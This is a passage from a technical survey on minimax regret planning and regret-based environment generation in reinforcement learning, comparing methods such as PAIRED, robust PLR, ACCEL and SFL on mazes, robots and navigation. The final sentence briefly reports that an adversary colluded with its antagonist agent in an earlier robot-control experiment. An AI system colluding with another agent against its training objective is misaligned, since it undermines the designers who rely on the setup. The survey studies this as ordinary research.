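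Cumulative expected myopic regret, an earlier approximation by Ahmed and colleagues, compares only the immediate costs of the actions available in each state. In the model where leaving has a cost of 0 and the shortcut has a cost of 10, it gives the main road a regret of 0. Moving on to B has no immediate cost, so the approximation leaves out the cost of 4 that the agent will incur there.

### Where the recursion goes wrong

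To plan with several models, Rigter and colleagues turned the regret equation into a version of robust value iteration. It first solves every model to obtain $v^*$. Then it sweeps through the states, and in each one it finds every action's worst model and picks the action whose worst value is lowest:

$$R(s) = \min_a \max_i \Big[\text{gap}_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_i(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s')\Big]$$

Here $i$ ranges over the models. The paper claimed that this recursion finds the exact minimax regret policy when the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the set of models is (s,a)-rectangular. It argued that an adversary gains nothing from changing the model at each step when the set has this property.

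The authors later found that this claim is wrong. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) withdraws it and describes the method as an approximation.

In the two-state example, the recursion fails even though the two costs are independent. In B, the highest gap is 4 for the main road and 6 for the shortcut, so the recursion selects the main road and sets $R(B) = 4$. In A, moving on has a gap of 4 if leaving is free and the shortcut costs 10, and adding $R(B)$ raises this to 8. Leaving has a highest gap of 6, so the recursion selects leaving, even though moving on and taking the main road has a lower maximum regret.

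No single model can produce the figure of 8, because the recursion uses a shortcut cost of 10 when it calculates the gap in A and 0 when it calculates the gap in B. The gaps are dependent even though the action costs are independent, because the gap in A contains $v^*(B)$. The result is still an upper bound on the policy's true maximum regret, since an adversary that can switch models can also keep the same one.

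Unlike maximin, minimax regret can require randomization even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. In this example, an agent that leaves with probability 5/8 and otherwise takes the shortcut has a maximum expected regret of 3.75, which is lower than any deterministic policy can achieve.

### Planning several steps at a time

Most realistic uncertainties are linked across states. An ocean current that runs north in one place probably runs north nearby too, but an adversary that can change the model at every step doesn't have to respect that link. Rigter and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a plan for the next $n$ steps, which they call an option, and make the adversary keep one model for that long. With $n = 1$, this is the recursion above. As $n$ grows, the method approaches the original problem. In the two-state example, $n = 2$ covers the whole episode, so the method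 picks the main road.

If an option can use everything the agent has seen since the option began, multiplying $n$ by a whole number can lower the upper bound on regret but never raise it. The algorithm instead uses options that depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken, because these are easier to compute.

The method requires a lot of computation because it must solve a mixed-integer program for every state on every sweep. The program's size grows with the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps, which can be exponential in $n$, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with its size.

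### Measured regret

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with linked uncertainties, so the withdrawn claim does not affect the results. In the medical task, a planner chooses among three treatments over several days for a patient whose response is unknown. In the rescue task, an agent crosses a grid knowing only roughly where the swamps and obstacles are. Each problem in these two tasks had 15 sampled models. In the third task, an underwater glider has to reach a point in the Norwegian Sea. Its departure time is unknown but falls between 6 am and 6 pm, and the 12 models come from hourly forecasts of the currents.

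The table gives the average maximum regret. On each problem, each method's score is divided by the worst method's score, so lower is better and 1 is the worst possible.

| Task | Regret, $n=1$ | Regret, $n=2$ | Regret, $n=3$ | Myopic regret, $n=1$ | Myopic regret, $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| Rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.840 | 0.521 |
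| Glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.813 | 0.696 |

Longer options helped on all three tasks, and myopic regret did badly. On the medical problems, average computation time rose from 5 seconds at $n=1$ to 21 seconds at $n=2$ and 78 seconds at $n=3$.

The maximin policy had significantly higher maximum regret than the three-step method on every task. The difference was largest on the rescue task, where maximin's maximum regret was about 0.65. Most of the three-step method's improvement there came from its longer options, since the one-step method still had a maximum regret of 0.576. On the medical problems, the one-step method did no better than maximin.

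The maximin policies came from standard robust value iteration, which adds pessimism by treating the uncertainties as independent. Some of their disadvantage may come from this pessimism rather than from the maximin objective. The tests measured only regret, so they do not show how much higher the regret-based policies' worst-case cost was.

Another baseline, a mixed-integer program by Ahmed and colleagues, keeps one model for the whole episode and finds the best policy among those that always take the same action in a given state. It had low regret on the rescue and glider tasks, but it scaled poorly and could not solve the medical problems within the 600-second limit. Rigter and colleagues' method did better with the longer options. They attribute this to an option having a limited memory of how many steps have passed.

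### Why even one policy is hard to find

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos et al., 2026) proves that minimax regret planning is NP-hard even for a single deterministic policy without memory. The proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, to this planning problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses with three conditions each, such as "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or d". The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one condition hold in every clause.

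The proof turns each clause into a model. All the models share the same states, one for each variable, and in each state the policy chooses true or false. If the choice satisfies the model's clause, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent moves to the next variable, and it receives nothing if no choice satisfies the clause.

Any single clause is easy to satisfy, so the best achievable return is 1 in every model. A policy has zero regret in all of them only if its choices satisfy every clause at once. Finding out whether the lowest possible maximum regret is zero therefore answers the 3-SAT problem. (The proof leaves out discounting, but larger rewards for later successes would cancel its effect.)

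The same proof covers maximin, because the best achievable return is the same in every model, so the difficulty is not specific to regret.

### An exact solver

The solver by Lutz and colleagues, KAPS, avoids checking every policy by ruling out large groups of them. For a single policy, it works as follows:

1. Start with the group of all deterministic, memoryless policies.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the regret of every policy in the group. To do this, solve each model separately using only the actions that the group allows, and take the largest loss compared with the unrestricted optimum.
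3. If the bound is no lower than the regret of the best policy found so far, discard the group.
4. Otherwise, average the models, solve the average model, and check the resulting policy's regret in the real ones.
5. Pick the undecided state that this policy visits most often. Split the group into policies that take the suggested action there and policies that don't, and return to step 2 for each.

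In the two-state example, suppose the solver has found the main road, which has a maximum regret of 4. Policies that leave from A have a maximum regret of at least 6, because leaving can cost 6 when the shortcut costs 0. Policies that move on to B have a maximum regret of at least 4, because leaving can cost 0 when the cheapest route through B costs 4. Neither group can improve on 4, so the main road is the best deterministic choice.

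Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with earlier methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem on a laptop. The table gives the maximum regret for five of these problems.

| Problem | States | Models | Three-step options | Mixed-integer program | KAPS | Time for KAPS to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1 second |
| Large rescue | 100 | 20 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 | Not proved |
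| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 197 seconds |
| Machine maintenance | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 9 seconds |
| Frozen lake | 64 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Not proved |

KAPS had the lowest regret, sometimes tied with other methods, on 11 of the 13 problems. On the other two, the mixed-integer program's regret was lower by 0.01. KAPS also proved that its policy was optimal on nine problems, while the mixed-integer program did so on three.

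The comparison somewhat disadvantages the options of Rigter and colleagues, because every method had to return a policy that depends only on the state. It also has no maximin baseline, so it shows which solver finds lower regret but not how minimax regret compares with maximin as an objective.

### Preparing two policies instead of one

Sometimes the true model becomes known shortly before the policy has to act. A rescue team, for example, may learn which roads are blocked when it arrives, too late to train for a new plan. It could still choose among a few plans that it had practised in advance. KAPS can therefore also prepare a set of $k$ policies:

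$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k} \; \max_i \; \min_j \; \text{Regret}_i(\pi_j)$$

Here $i$ ranges over the models and $j$ over the prepared policies. The solver divides the models into $k$ groups and finds one policy for each group.

Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret on every benchmark. On the smallest frozen lake problem, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in unknown places, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00. For at least one layout of the holes, it almost never reached the goal, although another policy almost always would have. With two policies, regret fell to zero on this problem and on a power management problem. On the other benchmarks, adding more policies reduced regret further, but by smaller amounts.

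These gains depend on someone identifying the true model before the policy starts. Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because such a policy could infer the model from its observations and then switch its behaviour, which would amount to combining several policies in one. A designer wants that adaptation in a robot whose mass is unknown.

### What an exact solution certifies

An exact solver computes a policy's true maximum regret over the listed models, which also limits how far the policy's worst-case return can fall below the maximin value. It also computes a lower bound on the maximum regret of every policy in the class it searches. PAIRED can't provide either number, since its estimate of regret can be low just because its antagonist or generator is weak. An exact solver provides both even if its run is interrupted. On the large rescue problem, KAPS stopped with a policy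 whose maximum regret was 1.06, and had shown that no deterministic, memoryless policy could get below about 0.91.

The certificate covers only the models on the list. When $\theta$ is continuous, the list is only a sample, and the policy's regret may be higher in the true environment than in any sampled model. Rigter and colleagues tested their policies on 100 additional models per problem. Longer options still helped on all three tasks, but the gap between methods on the glider task was smaller than before.

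Whether exact planning is practical depends on more than the number of states. When preparing two policies, KAPS solved every tested version of the maintenance problem within about 100 seconds, including versions with 501 states and others with 100 models. But when preparing a single policy for frozen lakes with 36 or more squares, it could not prove optimality within five minutes. A lake with 64 squares and four actions has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ deterministic policies, and the solver's bounds did not rule out enough of them.

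PAIRED's mazes are far beyond this range. There are more than $10^{40}$ ways to place 50 walls on 169 squares, and the agent sees only a small patch of the maze, so it needs memory.

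## What the transfer experiments show

Exact solvers can't handle mazes as large as PAIRED's, so the evidence for regret-based generation comes from testing trained policies in new environments. Researchers usually test regret-based generation in mazes and robust reinforcement learning on simulated robots with altered physics. Only a few experiments train with both a regret-based generator and a return-minimizing adversary.

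### PAIRED's maze tests

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and a return-minimizing adversary. They built the adversary by removing the antagonist from PAIRED and rewarding the generator for lowering the protagonist's return. The network architectures stayed the same. They trained five policies per method, using a different random seed for each, and ran every policy ten times in each of six test environments.

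Three of the test environments were easy. Two of these only changed the number of blocks, and policies from all three methods transferred well to them, although the return-minimizing adversary's policies did significantly worse with 50 blocks. The other three environments, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were hand-made and required much longer routes. PAIRED had a large lead in all three. The table shows the share of successful trials in two of them.

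| Test | Domain randomization | Return-minimizing adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials but only five training runs, so a single policy that succeeded nine times out of ten would be enough to produce PAIRED's 18% in the Maze.

Dennis and colleagues searched the shared training settings equally for all methods. PAIRED had two additional settings: whether the agents trained on regret, and whether negative regret estimates counted as zero. For the transfer tests, they first narrowed the search to settings that gave the adversary a high reward, then chose among these using separate validation mazes. A return-minimizing adversary gets the highest reward when the protagonist always fails, so the first step may have discarded the settings from which its protagonist could learn most.

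The experiments also included a return-minimizing method with three adversaries and three agents, modeled on POET, an evolutionary method that generates terrain for a walking robot. These agents learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained with domain randomization, so training with several adversaries was not enough to fix the problem.

PAIRED's lead over domain randomization depended partly on the number of wall blocks. PAIRED's generator could place up to 50, while the domain randomization baseline had a budget of 25. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 50 blocks for both methods, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. According to the paper's appendix, random mazes with 50 blocks have enough structure to teach highly robust behaviour. After about 500 million training steps,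 agents trained with domain randomization solved almost all of the test mazes.

### The hopper test

The hopper experiment by Dennis and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison with RARL. After 100 rounds of training without an adversary, the policies faced one whose strength gradually rose to match the robot's. At full strength, the return-minimizing adversary drove the reward to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

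Dennis and colleagues then tested the policies on hoppers with different masses and frictions. The policy from return-minimizing training did poorly, and the PAIRED policy was more robust.

The force limit explains much of this result. If an adversary as strong as the robot applies its maximum torque to a joint, the robot can cancel that torque but can't turn the joint the other way. If the adversary has a quarter of the robot's strength, the robot can still turn the joint the other way with three-quarters of its own strength. Vinitsky and colleagues set their limit at a quarter, and training against three such adversaries made their hopper much more robust. If the limit in the PAIRED experiment rose at a constant rate from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it, it passed a quarter after 50 of the 300 rounds.

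Dennis and colleagues tuned the learning rate and one other training setting separately for each method, but not the force limit, although excessive force was already a known cause of instability in RARL. Their return-minimizing adversary also couldn't react to the robot's posture, as RARL's adversary can. The experiment therefore doesn't show how PAIRED compares with well-tuned RARL. It also doesn't show whether PAIRED improves on ordinary training, because it compared PAIRED only with the return-minimizing adversary.

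### Replay instead of a learned generator

Jiang and colleagues found that random search could replace PAIRED's generator. Their method, robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), alternates between two kinds of episode. In the first, the policy runs in a random environment without learning, and the algorithm stores the environment if its estimated regret is high. In the second, the policy trains in a stored environment.

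Skipping half of the available training data seems wasteful, but Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose a fraction $p$ of training uses environments with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones. Let $B^-$ and $B^+$ be the lowest and highest possible returns, and let $R^*$ be the lowest achievable maximum regret. At a Nash equilibrium,

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \;\le\; R^* + 2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

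If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training is random, the last term is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The term falls to 0.1 with 5% random training and to 0 with none. Like PAIRED's guarantee, this result holds only if training uses true regret and reaches an equilibrium.

In the main maze experiments, every method had 25 blocks and trained ten policies for 250 million steps. Robust PLR solved significantly more test mazes than domain randomization. Well before the end of training, it also surpassed the results that Dennis and colleagues reported for PAIRED after 3 billion steps.

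In a second test, policies trained on generated racetracks, each defined by up to 12 control points, and then drove on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. Robust PLR again beat domain randomization, but PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. PAIRED's generator exploited differences between the two agents by building tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and these tracks became simpler over time. Adding replay improved PAIRED substantially, but it still did worse than domain randomization. Methods with the same objective therefore did better or worse than domain randomization depending on how they searched for environments.

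Some of PAIRED's weakness can be fixed. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observed that PAIRED's generator used fewer and fewer blocks until the mazes were almost empty. A larger bonus for varied choices raised PAIRED's success rate in the Labyrinth from 46% to 70%. ACCEL, a stronger method from 2022, scored 73%. The improvement is uncertain because these averages cover five runs each and have standard errors of about 20 percentage points.

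### Editing environments that are already useful

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL. It adds an editing step to robust PLR:

1. Start with simple environments, such as empty rooms.
2. Train in a stored environment with high estimated regret.
3. Make a few random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
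4. Run the policy in the edited version without learning, and store it if its estimated regret is high.

Random search becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows, because useful combinations become rarer. Editing helps if similar environments tend to have similar regret, because a small change to a useful maze then often produces another useful one.

Averaged over the middle half of results, ACCEL's solve rate on the standard test mazes approached 100%, while robust PLR's was below 80%. On a much larger maze, ACCEL succeeded in 53% of episodes and robust PLR in 25%, while the other methods failed. The standard-maze results for PAIRED and the return-minimizing adversary came from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who trained these methods for 250 million steps, compared with about 350 million for ACCEL.

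A walking experiment is more relevant to robots. Eight parameters controlled the stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness of the terrain that a simulated two-legged robot had to cross. On a scale where 100% is close to optimal, ACCEL scored almost 75%, nearly three times robust PLR's score. Domain randomization, PAIRED and the return-minimizing adversary also did poorly. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect many of the terrains were too hard to learn from. Falling carried a penalty of 100, so the agents may have learned to stay upright without trying to walk forward.

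The return-minimizing baseline here used POET's objective but not its safeguard against impossible terrain. POET keeps a terrain only if the agent's return falls between 50 and 300, a range its designers chose by hand. As in the hopper test, the baseline lacked the kind of constraint that can keep worst-case training useful.

POET produces specialists that can cross very hard terrain. ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded when Parker-Holder and colleagues tested them on the settings of six terrains that POET's agents had solved. Nine of ACCEL's ten training runs produced an agent that crossed at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because each POET specialist solved one fixed terrain, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random terrain with the same settings on every attempt.

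ACCEL's large lead over robust PLR also shows how much the search procedure matters. Both methods use the same regret estimate to select environments, but ACCEL also edits environments and starts with simple ones. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested these changes separately. Editing improved results in both the mazes and the walking task, and starting with simple environments mattered more in the walking task.

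Later maze results show that a method's apparent lead can also depend on when training stops. *TRACED* tests another regret estimate, which includes a model's error in predicting the environment's transitions. The table gives solve rates after 10,000 policy updates, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 10% | 2% |
| Robust PLR | 50% | 13% |
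| ACCEL | 60% | 41% |
| TRACED | 93% | 70% |

In the Maze, ACCEL solved more than three times as many trials as robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, however, ACCEL scored 59% and robust PLR 52%, so most of ACCEL's early lead came from learning faster. TRACED's results also vary between experiments. In another comparison in the paper, again with ten runs and 10,000 updates, TRACED scored 100% in the Labyrinth and 59% in the Maze.

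### Whether the scores measure regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the minimax regret objective explains any transfer advantage of regret-based methods. They checked whether the usual regret estimates measure regret.

The experiments used JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal using laser measurements of its distance to nearby obstacles. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on a solvable map. Ignoring any bonus for speed, its regret on that map is $1-p$, so a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises.

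Rutherford and colleagues tested two common regret estimates on 2,500 maps, spread evenly over the range of success rates. Both estimates rose with the success rate instead of falling, with a correlation of 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. Methods that use these scores can therefore spend much of their training on maps the policy has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues attribute the problem to the value network, which probably can't predict returns accurately when the robot sees only part of the map.

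They then tested true regret by ranking only solvable maps by $1-p$. This is generally impractical because it requires knowing which maps are solvable. When the ranking included unsolvable maps, training did poorly because those maps got the highest scores, although their true regret is zero.

Their own method, sampling for learnability (SFL), uses the score $p(1-p)$ instead. This score is zero for maps that the policy always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. By default, SFL runs the policy on 5,000 random maps and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then makes 50 policy updates, training on half stored maps and half random ones, before searching again.

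Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 randomly generated solvable maps. The table shows how many maps each method almost always failed or almost always solved, after averaging over training runs.

| Method | Success rate below 10% | Success rate of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 179 | 9,386 |
| PLR with maximum Monte Carlo | 91 | 9,625 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 85 | 9,459 |
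| True regret | 37 | 9,835 |
| SFL | 28 | 9,797 |

In this test, the flawed regret estimates were still useful, since the number of maps on which agents almost always failed was about half as large with PLR and ACCEL as with domain randomization. Selecting by true regret reduced that number much further, which suggests that the objective is sound and that poor estimates limit its results. But SFL did about as well without using regret.

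With four robots on the same map, the practical regret estimates no longer helped. SFL succeeded at least 90% of the time on 8,284 of 10,000 maps, and domain randomization on 7,096. The two versions of PLR reached that rate on 6,843 and 6,507 maps, and ACCEL on 4,943. Rutherford and colleagues couldn't easily calculate true regret in this setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better regret estimate would have beaten domain randomization.

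Mead and colleagues provide further evidence that regret estimates matter. Replacing the usual scores with their maximised negative advantage improved both replay-based methods and learned generators. Combined with their generator, which builds the maze as the agent explores, the new score matched or exceeded replay methods in small mazes and did substantially better in large ones. These results support the idea behind regret-based generation, although part of the gain comes from the new generator.

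The transfer gains of PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL can't be attributed to minimax regret alone, because their regret estimates are inaccurate and their results depend heavily on how they search for environments. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that training improves when it concentrates on environments that are solvable but not yet mastered.

### How the choice of measure affects the result

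The table compares the conditions and measures in the main experiments, including earlier ones on robust training and active domain randomization.

| Experiment | Methods compared | Test conditions | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, mazes | PAIRED, return-minimizing adversary, domain randomization | Six new mazes | Solve rate |
| Dennis and colleagues, hopper | PAIRED, return-minimizing adversary | Changed mass and friction | Return |
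| Jiang and colleagues, racing | PLR, PAIRED, domain randomization | 20 Formula One tracks | Return |
| Parker-Holder and colleagues, walking | ACCEL, PLR, PAIRED, return-minimizing adversary, domain randomization | New terrain | Return |
| Rutherford and colleagues, navigation | SFL, PLR, ACCEL, true regret, domain randomization | 10,000 random solvable maps | Success rate on each method's worst maps |
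| Pinto and colleagues | RARL, ordinary training | Changed mass and friction, new adversary | Return |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | One or more adversaries, domain randomization, ordinary training | Changed mass and friction | Mean return |
| Reddi and colleagues | QARL, RARL, ordinary training | Changed physics, new adversary | Return |
| Mehta and colleagues | Active and ordinary domain randomization | Harder simulator settings, real robot arms | Task performance |

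The solve rate on hand-made mazes depends on which mazes the researchers choose. The standard ones contain long walls, and successful policies from both robust PLR and ACCEL learned to follow a wall on one side. Policies can learn this from training mazes with many walls, whatever the generator's objective, which may be why domain randomization did so well with 50 blocks. In a comparison by Rutherford and colleagues, most methods scored similarly on hand-made mazes, but SFL did significantly better when each method was scored on its own worst mazes from a large random sample.

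A policy can score badly in an environment by chance, which makes its worst environments hard to identify. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on each of 10,000 maps, and researchers run it ten times on each. Its average success rate on the 100 lowest-scoring maps will be about 9%, purely because of bad luck. Rutherford and colleagues therefore run the policy again on the maps they have selected and report only the new results, which in this example would be close to the true 50%.

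Solve rates also can't show whether a policy favours worst-case return or worst-case regret when every maze allows a success rate of 1, because regret is then 1 minus the success rate. They can show how well the two objectives work for training, but not which is more appropriate when some environments allow much higher returns than others.

Domain randomization roughly optimizes mean return over its training range, so comparing methods by mean return over a grid of masses and frictions favours it when the grid covers that range evenly. A policy can have a high mean and still do badly in a few settings, as in the *EPOpt* hopper experiment.

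The worst return on the grid is closer to the objective of RARL and robust MDPs, but one very hard setting can determine the ranking. A policy that does slightly better in that setting ranks first even if it earns far less in every other setting. Ranking by highest regret would take that loss into account.

Measuring regret on such a grid requires estimating the best achievable return in every setting. A grid of ten masses and ten frictions could require training 100 specialist policies. Even then, a specialist that failed to learn would make every other policy's regret look too low.

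**Return under a newly trained adversary** measures how well a policy withstands the attacks available to that adversary, and can favour policies trained against similar attacks. Tests with changed physics can also rank methods differently. In experiments by Reddi and colleagues, RARL did worse than ordinary training against a newly trained adversary but better when the physics changed. An adversary that learns poorly will also make a policy look more robust than it is.

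No experiment in the table, including Dennis and colleagues' hopper test, compares a regret-based generator with an adversary that reacts to the robot's state under a tuned force limit. Rutherford and colleagues criticize robust reinforcement learning methods for being too conservative and favouring unsolvable environments, but they didn't include one in their experiments. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training both on the same robot, tuning each one's force limit, and reporting mean return, worst return and regret over the same grid. Giving both adversaries access to the robot's state would make the comparison fairer to RARL, but it could also let PAIRED's adversary collude with the antagonist, as happened in the early robot-control experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe.
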